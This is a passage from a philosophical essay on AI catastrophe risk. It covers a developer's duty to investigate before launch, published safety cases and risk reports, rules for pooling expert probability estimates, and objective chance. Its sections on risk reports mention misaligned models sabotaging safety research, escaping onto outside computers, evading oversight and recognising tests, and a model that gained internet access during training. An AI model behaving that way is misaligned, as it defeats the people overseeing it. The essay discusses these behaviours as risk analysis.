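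Insiders can have much more evidence than outsiders. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's August 2026 risk assessment covered an internal model called "Model 2", which the company does not plan to release. Such a model can still endanger people outside the company, who cannot test it themselves.

Nobody could use a person's prospects to decide anything if those prospects depended on the results of tests that nobody has run. This is a problem for anyone who might want to include whatever the developer could have discovered in the evidence that sets a person's prospects. Burri considers a similar proposal, that her ideal reasoner should carry out any missing studies herself, and rejects it as too demanding for ordinary agents. That objection is more convincing for a dog owner than for a company with thousands of computers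 and its own research staff.

It seems clearer to treat investigation as a separate duty. Suppose the evidence supports a p of 15 percent, so that launching now gives the person an expected gain of 2.5 years. The developer could first run a test that would expose 80 percent of catastrophic systems and give a false alarm for 10 percent of safe ones. If it launched only after a pass, her expected gain would be

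(0.85 × 0.9 × 10) − (0.15 × 0.2 × 40) = 6.45 years.

Testing gains her almost 4 years, minus whatever she loses from the delay. If the developer launches at once, she is better off than if it never launched, but she still has a complaint because it passed up an option that was far better for her.

Meeting the 20 percent threshold is therefore not enough to justify a launch, even when everybody accepts the evidence. The threshold comes from comparing launching now with never launching, but a developer can nearly always wait and learn more. The duty to investigate ends when people would learn too little from another test to justify the delay, which happens sooner for someone who is dying.

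An investigation can change what a company has to do. OpenAI suspected that its model GPT-6 Astra might reach a critical level of ability in cybersecurity, so it gathered more evidence and ran further evaluations. In September 2026, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did reach that level and therefore needed stronger safeguards. The model would have been just as capable if OpenAI had stopped investigating while the matter was still uncertain.

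### Safety cases and risk reports

Developers have begun to publish arguments that connect their evidence to a conclusion about risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers already write safety cases in other industries where failures can kill. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

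By November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, it had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moved from research to use by staff and another before release. It described separate protections for each stage, beginning with sealed-off environments for models in training. Earlier that autumn, it had paused training of its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access.

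These documents come closer to p in the running example than any survey, because they concern what particular systems might do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is the most detailed recent attempt. Its longest argument concerns misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic divides the argument into eight claims and grades many of them in words. For example, Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour generally.

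*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong forum post, describes how Anthropic estimates the risk from misaligned models. Anthropic lists eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or escaping onto outside computers. It then estimates the harm from each type of misalignment by combining factors such as how likely the misalignment is and how likely safeguards are to stop it. The post treats the first claim, that the models are unlikely to be good at evading oversight, as the most important. Much of the rest relies on Anthropic not having seen signs of serious misalignment, which is reassuring only if those signs would have been visible.

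How reassuring it is to find nothing depends on how likely monitoring was to detect a flaw. Suppose the initial chance of a hidden flaw that would end in catastrophe was 10 percent. If monitoring would have revealed such a flaw nine times out of ten, finding nothing reduces the probability to 1.1 percent. If monitoring would have revealed it only one time in five, the probability falls only to 8.2 percent. For someone to whom success would bring 2 extra years, the launch then means an expected gain of 1.5 years in the first case and an expected loss of 1.4 years in the second. Anthropic lists among its limitations that its models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes and may recognise tests more often than it thinks.

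Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two models released in September rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low", and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. An evidential probability should change in this way, since a company that learns its tests are less reliable than it thought should be less confident that its models are safe. But these grades are hard to use, because a person cannot compare a word with her threshold. If "very low" meant 1 percent and "low" meant 5, the change would turn a launch that gave her 2 extra years from a good gamble into a slightly bad one.

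Outsiders who cannot check a probability estimate can still check the argument for it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines the part of Anthropic's February 2026 report that covers AI that automates research. The reviewers, who had access to unpublished material, concluded that the report did not adequately support its rating of the risk as very low. Their conclusion illustrates the evidence-relative standard, because one can reject an argument for "very low" without showing that the risk is high.

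*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) later assessed the August argument for METR. The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to redact their review or veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Still, readers have to trust that a more damaging review would also have been published. OpenAI has since tried a different arrangement, described in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR and three other organisations work on site, under agreed rules for resolving disputes and publishing results. Arrangements like this could let favourable private evidence count in support of a launch, provided the assessors can also publish unfavourable evidence.

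### Refusing to give a number

Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody should base public policy on a probability of extinction from AI. They recognise three ways to justify an estimate to a sceptic. The first is to generalise from past cases, but there is no suitable reference class. The second is to deduce the figure from a reliable model of the world, as with asteroid impacts, but nobody has such a model of technological progress and governance. The third is to offer a personal judgement, which they think only lets the forecaster avoid explaining the estimate. They find it telling that participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used no quantitative models and mostly speculated much as other people do.

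They argue that a good track record would not help either, because it cannot show whether someone exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 percent. Showing which forecaster was better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

This result matters less for a person's prospects than for policy. The person in the running example gains 9.5 years if p is 1 percent and almost exactly 10 if it is one in a million, so she can ignore the difference, but a government that multiplies p by billions of lives cannot. The estimates that would change her verdict lie roughly between 5 and 50 percent. Forecasters can demonstrate skill with probabilities of that size on ordinary questions, though that skill may not carry over to AI catastrophe.

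Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so anyone who wants to restrict AI development must be able to justify the estimate behind the restriction. They do not object to private decision-makers using forecasts, but they think governments should choose policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

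They have kept to this position in a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which makes reducing uncertainty a central aim of policy and recommends resilience as the main protection against catastrophe. According to a summary in Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they again contrast AI risk estimates with the actuarial data that insurers use. They decline to quantify probabilities, but they call the future they describe their "median outcome", which is hard to understand without some idea of how likely the alternatives are.

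Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, agrees that a single probability suits the subject badly, but he would add numbers instead of removing them. He imagines a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. A reasonable estimate of the chance of rolling a star is one third, but given what the person has seen, the die could have anywhere from one to four stars. Lohn suggests asking experts how certain they are that a catastrophe will happen, how certain they are that it won't, and how much they don't know.

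An estimate of 25 percent could come from someone who is 25 percent certain of catastrophe and 75 percent certain of safety, or from someone who is 0.1 percent certain of catastrophe, 0.3 percent certain of safety, and assigns the remaining 99.6 percent to ignorance. Either way, the person in the running example expects to lose 2.5 years. But the second estimate rests on hardly any evidence, so an investigation is much more likely to change the verdict. A developer that had only an estimate of the second kind would have a particularly strong duty to investigate.

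However weak the evidence is, a government still has to permit or forbid the launch. Permitting it because the estimates are unreliable would still be good for the person in the example only if p is below 20 percent, and forbidding it would be good for her only if p is above that. A government that claims to act for her benefit has therefore taken a position on whether the risk is above the threshold, even if it never mentions a number. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that restrictions on AI development are "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk). One of their readers asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk, and whether policies should also do good if the risk is high.

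They could answer that comparing two risks is often easier than measuring either. Someone can know that a seat belt makes her safer without knowing her chance of a crash. But people understand how seat belts work, whereas the effect of restrictions depends on the same unknown facts about technology and governance that make the probability of extinction hard to estimate.

Their stronger answer is that coercion needs a justification, so the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. Häggström places that burden on developers, because a launch also imposes something on people without their consent. On Oberdiek's view, too, developers owe a justification to the people they put at risk, and the fact that nobody knows how large the risk is does not provide one.

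## Combining expert estimates into one figure

A person may accept that the evidence sets her prospects but be unable to judge it herself. She could ask several experts and combine their answers into one estimate using a fixed rule. Experts have read research that she hasn't, and one expert's overestimate may offset another's underestimate. If an independent body chooses the experts and the rule in advance, the developer doesn't get to set the estimate.

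### Three rules and five experts

The most familiar rule is the arithmetic mean. For n experts with estimates p₁ to pₙ, it gives

(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)/n.

The geometric mean of odds starts by turning each probability into odds, o = p/(1 − p), so 25 percent becomes odds of 1 to 3. One then multiplies the experts' odds, takes the nth root and turns the result back into a probability:

O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), pooled estimate = O/(1 + O).

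The median is the middle estimate when all of them are in order, or the average of the middle two if n is even.

Suppose five experts put p at 0.1, 1, 5, 25 and 90 percent. The person in the running example then faces these prospects:

| Rule | Pooled estimate | Expected gain if success adds 10 years | Expected gain if success adds 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 24% | −2.1 years | −8.2 years |
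| Geometric mean of odds | 6.5% | +6.8 years | −0.7 years |
| Median | 5% | +7.5 years | −0.1 years |

With a threshold of 20 percent, the launch is a bad gamble by the mean and a good one by the other two rules. With a threshold of 4.8 percent, it is a bad gamble by all three, though only just by the median. The mean and median also conflict in the AI researchers' survey answers from 2023. For any threshold between 5 and 16.2 percent, a launch would be a bad gamble by their mean and a good one by their median.

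The choice of pooling rule matters less when the question is only whether an event is more likely than not. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) prove in *Every pooling rule has its world* that, for any two estimates, the mean and the geometric mean of odds fall on the same side of 50 percent. The two results can still fall on opposite sides of a lower threshold, such as 20 percent.

### Extreme estimates and zeros

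The mean is sensitive to high estimates. Without the expert at 90 percent, it would drop from 24 to 7.8 percent. But differences among very low estimates barely change it. If the most sceptical expert's estimate fell from 0.1 percent to one in a million, the mean would still be 24 percent, while the geometric mean of odds would drop from 6.5 to 1.7 percent. A launch that added 2 years would then look like a good gamble under the geometric mean. This sensitivity to very low estimates is a serious drawback of the geometric mean, because no feasible track record could show which of the sceptic's two figures was better.

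If one person gives a probability of zero, the geometric mean of odds is zero, or undefined if someone else answers 100 percent. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) therefore restricts geometric pooling to people who rule nothing out. That would exclude the AI researchers who answered 0 or 100 percent in a 2023 survey. When a set of forecasts contains both, *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sets the pooled forecast at 50 percent. In the running example that would mean an expected loss of 15 years, but the 50 percent is a convention for handling an undefined calculation and reflects nothing about AI. An analyst could replace each zero with a tiny number, but the result would then depend on the number chosen.

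Extreme estimates have little effect on the median because it doesn't depend on how far the other estimates are from the middle, but this isn't always an advantage. If 51 percent of experts put p at 1 percent and the rest put it at 90 percent, the median is 1 percent. It jumps to 90 percent if a few experts in the majority switch to the higher estimate.

### Properties a rule can keep or lose

Statisticians and philosophers have tried to choose between rules by asking what properties a good one should have. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) is an early survey of this work. One such property is that when all the experts learn the same thing, the combined figure should be the same whether they learn it before or after their estimates are pooled. The geometric rule has this property, but the mean doesn't.

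Suppose the five experts learn that the system has passed the safety test from the earlier example, which a dangerous system passes half the time and a safe one 95 percent of the time. If each expert updates by Bayes' rule, the mean of their new estimates is 20.2 percent. If an analyst instead updates the original mean of 24.2 percent, the result is 14.4 percent. The person expects to lose about a month under the first figure and to gain 2.8 years under the second. Whether the estimates are updated before or after they are combined, the geometric mean of odds gives 3.5 percent and the median gives 2.7 percent.

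Dietrich and List warn that, under a rule without this property, someone could manipulate the result by timing the release of information. For example, a developer with a good test result would do better to publish it after the panel had reported.

Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, think the mean's failure may be less damaging than it looks. If two people know equally much about horse racing, and one thinks a certain horse probably won yesterday while the other thinks it probably lost, the first seems to deserve more weight than before once the newspaper reports that it won. In the AI case, the expert at 90 percent gave the system only about a 55 percent chance of passing the test, while the most sceptical expert gave it 95 percent. If each expert's weight changes in proportion to the probability they gave the result, the worried expert's weight drops from 20 to 13 percent,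 and both calculations give 14.4 percent. The discrepancy therefore comes from keeping the weights equal after some experts have predicted the result better than others.

The mean has the advantage of giving the same probability of catastrophe however one divides catastrophe into kinds. Suppose two experts both put p at 20 percent. One sees an 18 percent chance that AI escapes human control and kills everyone, and a 2 percent chance that people use AI to kill everyone. The other reverses these figures. The mean is 20 percent whether one averages the totals or averages each kind and adds the results. The geometric rule also gives 20 percent if the only outcomes are catastrophe and no catastrophe. But if one pools the two kinds of catastrophe and no catastrophe separately, then rescales the results to add up to 100 percent, the probability of catastrophe comes to 13 percent. Both experts think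 the launch would exactly break even for the person, yet by the pooled figure she gains 3.5 years. Elkin and Pettigrew show the same effect with two weather forecasters who agree on the chance of rain but not on how heavy it will be.

However, *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) points out that averaging can create connections between events that no expert believes in. Suppose a catastrophe requires both that a system has dangerous aims and that its safeguards fail, and two experts agree that these are independent. One gives them probabilities of 80 and 50 percent, so the probability of catastrophe is 40 percent. The other gives them 20 and 10 percent, so it is 2 percent. The mean of these overall estimates is 21 percent, but averaging each step first and then multiplying gives 50% × 30%, or 15 percent. The threshold lies between 15 and 21 percent.

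A combined figure can differ depending on whether experts update on new evidence before or after their estimates are pooled. No formula can avoid this and also make the pooled probabilities of separate outcomes add up to the pooled probability that one of them happens, unless it adopts one expert's opinion. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that several statisticians, including Genest and Zidek, reply that a pooled opinion is nobody's belief and need not behave like one. That is reasonable if the figure only summarises what a panel thinks, but less convincing if a person uses it as her own estimate of the danger, because she will want to revise it when new evidence arrives.

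### Shared evidence, separate evidence and rival theories

The best rule depends partly on what evidence each expert has. Dietrich and List recommend geometric pooling when the experts all have the same evidence but interpret it differently. When each has evidence the others lack, any kind of average can give the wrong figure.

Suppose two experts both started at 5 percent, and each then found a different piece of evidence that raised their estimate to 15 percent. Each discovery multiplied the odds of catastrophe by about 3.4. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, someone who knew both should multiply the starting odds by 3.4 twice, which gives a probability of 37 percent. At that probability, the person in the example would expect to lose 8.6 years. All three rules instead give 15 percent, and so an expected gain of 2.5 years. If both experts had raised their estimates after reading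 the same report, 15 percent would be the right combined figure.

The mean suits a different situation, in which one of several accounts is correct and nobody knows which. Tammet and colleagues illustrate this with a question about "Cambridge" that could mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. Disagreement about AI catastrophe is similar in that it seems to come mostly from rival views of how the world works. If a person thinks each of the five experts is equally likely to have the right view, her probability of catastrophe should be 24 percent. If she instead gave the most worried expert less than about a 15 percent chance of being right, and divided the rest equally among the other four, her probability would fall below 20 percent.

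### Which rules forecast best

Pooling forecasts is usually more accurate than relying on one forecaster. In *Combining forecasts*, Clemen (1989) concluded from a large body of research that combining forecasts can substantially improve accuracy, and that simple methods often work reasonably well compared with complex ones.

Arithmetic guarantees part of the benefit, because the mean of several forecasts can never have a worse Brier score than the forecasters do on average. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) explains why. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If no catastrophe occurs, the five experts' average score is 0.18 and their mean scores 0.06. If one does occur, the scores are 0.69 and 0.57. This is a reason to prefer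 the mean to an expert picked at random, but the best expert may still do better.

The guarantee also depends on how one scores errors. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) describes a theorem by Neyman and Roughgarden, which matches each scoring rule that rewards honest forecasts with the pooling rule that guarantees the largest improvement over a random expert. That pooling rule is the mean for the Brier score and the geometric mean of odds for the logarithmic score, whose penalty grows without limit as the probability given to something that happens approaches zero.

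Tests on questions with known answers haven't shown that any of the simple rules is clearly best. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports Brier scores of 0.1140 for the mean of ten AI forecasts, 0.1138 for the median and 0.1182 for a single forecast. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found that the median generally did better than the mean in forecasting-tournament data, probably because the median is less sensitive to outliers.

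Peng and colleagues tested whether combining the estimates of two weaker language models could match the strongest model in their group. Among 1,121 pairs, the mean matched it in 6.2 percent of cases and the geometric mean of odds in 4.6 percent. A weighted sum, with weights learned from other questions whose answers were known, matched it in 28.1 percent.

These results offer limited help with AI catastrophe. A difference of 0.0002 in Brier score is little guide to a case where the mean is almost five times the median. We also can't use past extinctions to set each expert's weight and, judging by the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, we can't use accuracy on short-range questions either.

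### Whose estimates to include

Nobody has been able to learn about AI catastrophe from many past cases, as a cardiologist learns from seeing patients recover or die. Machine-learning researchers know how AI systems work, safety specialists know the arguments about how those systems might fail, and forecasters have practice turning vague evidence into probabilities.

These groups also know little about one another's subjects. Only 21 percent of the 111 AI experts surveyed in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. The safety researchers, about 9 percent of the sample, knew somewhat less about machine-learning methods than the other respondents. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, their average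 rating for the statement that people can always turn off AIs that behave badly was 1.3, compared with 2.9 among academics. The people who knew least about safety concepts were the least concerned. Not knowing these concepts may have made them less concerned, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about safety.

Whether the launch is a good gamble can depend on how the estimates are weighted. As a rough illustration, take the AI researchers' 2023 median of 5 percent and the 25 percent estimate from attendees of the existential-risk summit. Counting each of the 1,321 researchers and 59 attendees equally gives an average of 5.9 percent, and the person gains 7.1 years. Counting the two groups equally gives 15 percent, and she gains 2.5 years. The summit group would need more than three quarters of the weight to push the average above the 20 percent threshold. If the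 threshold is 4.8 percent, though, the launch is a bad gamble at any weighting.

Dietrich and List point out that if a person's weight varies from event to event, the averaged probabilities may no longer add up as probabilities should. This complicates the seemingly natural choice of giving each group more weight on its own subject, such as machine-learning researchers on what a system will be able to do and safety specialists on whether people could control it. One could instead split the risk into steps, ask the best-informed group about each and multiply the answers. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) divides the risk into four component probabilities but reports that no expert estimates were known for any of them.

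Elkin and Pettigrew describe the philosopher David Christensen's requirement that people who disagree with their equals explain the disagreement without relying on their own reasoning about the disputed question. By this standard, a developer may not give safety specialists less weight just because it finds their estimates too high. Citing the specialists' choice of career would not be enough either, since the same suspicion of bias applies to people who build AI.

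Some answers are a reason to doubt the person who gives them. In an example from Jennifer Lackey, a colleague denies that 2 + 2 = 4, which is a reason to doubt the colleague rather than the arithmetic. Certainty that an unprecedented catastrophe will happen, or that it won't, may likewise be a reason to doubt an expert. Leaving out such experts' estimates would remove the zeros that make the geometric rule fail, and the same reasoning would exclude answers of 100 percent.

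### Experts who make the same mistakes

Errors cancel only to the extent that they are independent. If n experts' errors all have the same variance, and any two of them have a correlation of r, their average is as precise as that of

n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent experts. With a correlation of 0.2, 1,321 researchers are worth about five. Like rival developers, experts can make correlated errors without ever consulting one another. A model in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* allows for such dependence, but to use it one has to estimate how strong the dependence is.

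Adding AI models to the panel would probably make its estimates even less independent. If the models are repeating published polls, as Kauk suspects, including them counts the same experts twice.

Some errors may push all the estimates in the same direction. *The Economics of p(doom)* quotes a warning that users of the forecasting site Metaculus can safely predict that humanity will survive, since their points won't matter if everybody dies. Adding forecasters with the same incentive would not correct that bias.

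### A number that nobody believes

Suppose half the experts put p at 1 percent and the other half put it at 49 percent. The mean is 25 percent, which no expert believes. A person who hears only the mean learns that she can expect to lose 2.5 years. She doesn't learn that half the experts think she would gain 9.5 years and the other half think she would lose 14.5. This should trouble a contractualist, because a justification owed to her ought to give reasons she can examine, and none of the experts could offer reasons for 25 percent.

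A pooled estimate can be a compromise, but the person at risk needs the best available guide to the danger, and a figure that represents every expert fairly may not be that. Dietrich and List explain that members of a group can act on a pooled estimate together while each keeps a different private opinion. Similarly, a family may agree on a holiday that none of its members would have chosen. Such a compromise is meant to be fair to the people whose wishes it combines, but experts are not entitled to have their opinions reflected in the estimate.

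Someone has to weigh the experts' views in any case. Listening to only one expert gives all the others a weight of zero. A government that decides by the person's expected years is in effect giving the optimistic half of the panel more than 60 percent of the weight if it permits the launch, and less than that if it forbids it. A government could avoid this by keeping the estimates separate, but it would then need some other rule for acting on them. Stating the weights at least lets the person challenge them.

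The developer or government still should not publish the number alone. It can also tell her how far the experts disagree, why they disagree, and what the figure would have been under a different rule. It should also choose the rule before it sees the estimates. Elkin and Pettigrew imagine a company that is liable for a harm if the probability it assigned to that harm, as a company, was above some threshold. If the threshold were 20 percent and the company's five directors held the estimates in the example, the company would be liable under the mean but not under the median. A board that could choose the rule after seeing the estimates would choose the median.

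## Objective chance and outcomes that may already be settled

A person's prospects may instead depend on the danger itself, rather than on a judgement of it that someone makes or ought to make. If a dam has a 10 percent chance of bursting tonight, the people asleep below it face that chance whatever the engineers believe. Steuwer bases a version of contractualism on objective chances of this kind. Its implications for AI depend on how much of the danger is still open when a company decides to launch, and how much is already settled but unknown.

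### Dust, Wheel and Gas

Steuwer presents the view through a series of cases, most of them from the philosopher Michael Otsuka. A comet carrying a deadly pathogen is heading for the United States, and each way of stopping it has a side effect. One would release a hazard over Florida and cause a man named Bob Johnson to lose his leg. In the case called Dust, the alternative would release a cloud over California that kills the one resident, out of forty million, who has a certain genetic predisposition, and nobody knows who that is.

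If each Californian's complaint against dying is discounted by a one in forty million chance of death, nobody in California can object nearly as strongly as Bob Johnson, and the government should release the dust. Steuwer finds this clearly wrong, because the risk looks small only as a result of the government's ignorance. "The Californian with the genetic predisposition" describes a particular living person, who is certain to die if the government releases the dust, so her complaint needs no discount and outweighs Bob Johnson's loss of a leg.

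In Wheel, a gigantic roulette wheel in the sky picks the victim. The wheel is indeterministic, meaning nothing about the world before the spin fixes where the ball will fall. One Californian will still die, but before the spin no particular person is going to be the victim. Everyone has a one in forty million chance of dying, and Steuwer concludes that the government may use the wheel to spare Bob Johnson's leg. Otsuka would sacrifice the leg in both cases.

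Gas is the case most like human extinction. There is a one in forty million chance that everyone in California dies together. The process is again indeterministic, and no Californian is in more danger than the rest under any description. Each has only a tiny complaint against releasing the gas, so the government may release it.

Johann Frick's version of ex ante contractualism leads to a different answer in Dust because he thinks it matters whether we can identify the victim. If doing so is impossible or too burdensome, he would treat the case as one in which many people each have a heavily discounted complaint. Steuwer replies that contractualism requires an act to be justifiable to each person, whether or not anyone can deliver the justification. Contractualists already count complaints that nobody will ever raise, so they should also count the complaint of someone whose name nobody knows.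 If the president learned that the victim was Charlotte Williams of Santa Barbara, the president could address her apology to Williams, but Williams would have no more to object to than before.

| Case | Probability of death for a named Californian | Chance of death for the person most at risk | Steuwer's view | Frick's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dust | 1 in 40 million | Certain | Spare the Californian | Spare Bob Johnson's leg |
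| Wheel | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 40 million | Spare Bob Johnson's leg | Spare Bob Johnson's leg |
| Gas | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 40 million | Spare Bob Johnson's leg | Spare Bob Johnson's leg |

These verdicts are based only on individual complaints. Stefánsson, in *Identified Person “Bias” as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances*, explains that Frick also gives weight to the number of lives at stake. Steuwer allows that enough expected deaths could override one person's complaint.

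### The single-person argument

One of Frick's main arguments starts with a single patient, whom a vaccine would protect from an unpleasant disease but expose to a minute risk of a lethal reaction. If taking the risk is in her interest and she is the only person affected, giving her the vaccine is surely permissible. A second patient in the same position has just as much reason to want it, and vaccinating him leaves her no worse off. By adding people one at a time, Frick concludes that vaccinating a whole population is permissible, even though someone in it will almost certainly die.

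Steuwer accepts this argument only when the risk is objective. If the lethal reaction comes from a genetic predisposition, someone in the population is already certain to die if vaccinated. A guardian who knew all the facts would refuse the vaccine on her behalf, and she would agree to it only because she didn't know them. If the reaction comes from a random mutation that has not happened yet, knowing everything about the patients would not change anyone's decision, so the argument holds.

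An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would not break the chain in this way, because the verdict under full information would be the same for every person with the same stakes. So Frick and Steuwer can agree on how to treat such a launch and disagree only about which probability to use.

### The doomed and the luckless

Steuwer calls a victim "doomed" if the act made her death certain, and "luckless" if she had a real chance of escaping. He thinks a doomed victim has the stronger complaint. He takes the idea from John Broome's remark that when scarce goods are shared out, whoever goes without has some grounds for complaint, but more if she could never have received anything.

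Steuwer's main example is a wartime story told by Anatol Rapoport, who could not vouch for its truth. Pilots at an Allied air base in the South Pacific had a one-in-four chance of surviving their missions. The commanders could have sent out only half the planes, carrying extra bombs instead of fuel for the return flight. Half the pilots would have been certain to die and the rest would have lived, doubling the survival rate. The base rejected the plan, and Steuwer thinks the best explanation is an objection to dooming people.

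Steuwer considers the plan just as objectionable if every pilot boards a plane and nobody knows which planes carry bombs. Each pilot could then estimate his risk of death at 50 percent instead of 75, but half of them would be doomed from takeoff. One might object that assigning the planes at random gives every pilot an objective 50 percent chance. Steuwer replies with a test borrowed from Frick, which requires each act in a sequence to be justifiable to everyone at the time of the act. Ordering the pilots to fly fails this test because the draw is already over by then.

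The example is less convincing from a pilot's point of view. Anyone who wanted to survive would prefer the sealed planes, and it is hard to see how the commanders could justify themselves to a man who died under the ordinary system because they refused to doom anybody. Stefánsson discusses a case from Nir Eyal that raises a similar doubt. During the Blitz, a power station worker notices a streetlamp left on, which makes a nearby house a likely target. If she turns it off, the bombs will fall on some other house. Stefánsson thinks that improving a person's chance of survival usually matters more when that chance is low, so he accepts that she has a reason to turn off the lamp, even at some expense, although the same number of people would probably die either way.

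These cases concern dangers that fall on some people and spare others. Suppose instead that a company must launch one of two finished AI models, one harmless and one that would kill everyone, and cannot tell them apart. It could pick the nearer one, which would doom either everyone or nobody, or toss a coin, which would give everyone an even chance. Nobody at risk has a reason to prefer the coin, since no one would escape at anyone else's expense. The difference between doomed and luckless victims therefore seems to matter much less when everyone shares one fate.

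### Chance in a deterministic world

If the laws of physics fix everything that happens, every event can seem to have a chance of either 0 or 1. Every victim of a road accident would then have been doomed all along, and Wheel would be no different from Dust.

Steuwer replies that a world can be deterministic at one level of description and not at another. Several sciences above the level of particles have probabilistic laws, which explain things such as why ice melts in water. Our ignorance could not explain that, so he concludes that the probabilities in these laws are objective. A complete history of people and everyday objects would not settle the next presidential election, even if a complete history of particles would. Steuwer thinks the level at which we describe agents and their actions is the one that matters morally, because it contains the options people actually have. A person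 can choose to flip a coin, which gives heads a chance of one half, but she cannot choose to flip it with a force between 0.18345 and 0.18348 newtons. Once the coin has landed under her hand, the outcome is settled, and one half is only her credence that it landed heads.

Stefánsson defends objective chances differently. He notes that on some accounts determinism leaves only chances of 0 and 1, but he adopts a theory from Roman Frigg and Carl Hoefer. On that theory, the chances are the numbers in whichever set of rules best combines simplicity, strength and fit with what happens in the world. One such rule would give each face of a symmetrical die an equal chance of landing up, even if physics fixes the result of every throw.

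He wants chances to be objective because he thinks having a chance can be good for someone even if nothing comes of it. A change in the evidence alone is not good for a person in that way. If new evidence suggests that a woman named Daphne is more likely to survive than her doctors thought, she will be glad to hear it, but her situation was already that good.

Steuwer's reply leaves unclear what belongs to the level of agents. The harm in Dust depends on a gene, but the government cannot choose to release the dust only on people without the predisposition, any more than a gambler can choose the exact force of a toss. If a history at the level of agents leaves out genes, the victim in Dust is as unlucky as the victim in Wheel, and Steuwer loses his central contrast between the two cases. If it includes genes, there is no clear reason to leave out a hidden crack in a brake pipe that will kill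 a driver next week. Steuwer treats road deaths in general as objectively risky, even though some of them follow from faults that already exist.

He could say that people can discover genes and cracks, but not the microscopic facts that settle a coin toss. That is a sensible place to draw the line, but it makes chance depend on what people can find out, and objective chance was appealing because it did not depend on anyone's knowledge.

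### What is already settled about an AI launch

A trained model is like the coin under the hand. It already has whatever aims training gave it, even if nobody knows what they are. It is also settled whether the training method works on systems of this kind, and mostly settled whether a given safeguard could contain a system with these abilities.

Other parts of the risk depend on choices that people have yet to make, such as whether operators notice a warning sign, a government orders a shutdown, or a thief steals the model. On Steuwer's account these are matters of chance, because nothing in these people's history fixes what they will do. The sceptics and the worried participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration were arguing largely about settled facts when they disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals. They also disagreed about how well society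 would respond, which is less settled.

A credence of 10 percent can therefore describe very different situations. Perhaps the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent on every hypothesis worth considering. Or perhaps there is a 10 percent probability that the training method has failed, in which case the chance is 95 percent, and a 90 percent probability that it has worked, in which case the chance is 0.5 percent. The overall credence is then

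(0.1 × 0.95) + (0.9 × 0.005) = 0.0995,

or almost exactly 10 percent. The table shows what each possible chance would mean for the person in the running example.

| Situation | Possible chance of catastrophe | Credence in that chance | Her expected gain at that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same chance on every hypothesis | 10% | 100% | +5 years |
| Method has failed | 95% | 10% | −37.5 years |
| Method has worked | 0.5% | 90% | +9.75 years |

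In both situations she can expect to gain about 5 years, but the company should act differently in each. If the chance depends on whether the method works, a perfect test would let the company launch only if the method works, and her expected gain would rise to almost 8.8 years. If the chance is 10 percent on every hypothesis, such a test would give the company no useful information.

The situations also differ over a series of launches. Suppose the company launches ten systems, one after another, stopping only if there is a catastrophe. If each launch has an independent 10 percent chance of catastrophe, the probability of a catastrophe during the series is 65 percent. If all ten depend on the same method, it is about 14 percent, since a method that works for one works for all. After a first launch without a catastrophe, p for the next would still be 10 percent in the first case, but about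 1 percent in the second. Häggström's calculation for repeated releases assumes the first case, with an independent risk of 2 percent for each release. That may be the safer assumption for AI, because a method that works on one system could fail on a more capable one.

### When the chance itself is unknown

In Dust, the government doesn't know the victim's name, but it knows that someone has the predisposition and that this person's chance of death is 100 percent. A company launching an AI system knows much less, because "the people exposed to a system with dangerous aims" might describe everyone alive or nobody. Describing people differently won't reveal the chance, so the company has to rely on its credences about it.

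The philosopher David Lewis proposed a rule, the Principal Principle, that connects credence to chance. If someone knows the chance of an event and has no special information about how it will turn out, her credence in the event should equal the chance. If she is unsure of the chance, her credence should therefore be an average of the chances she considers possible, each weighted by how probable she thinks it is. The figure of 0.0995 was an average of this kind.

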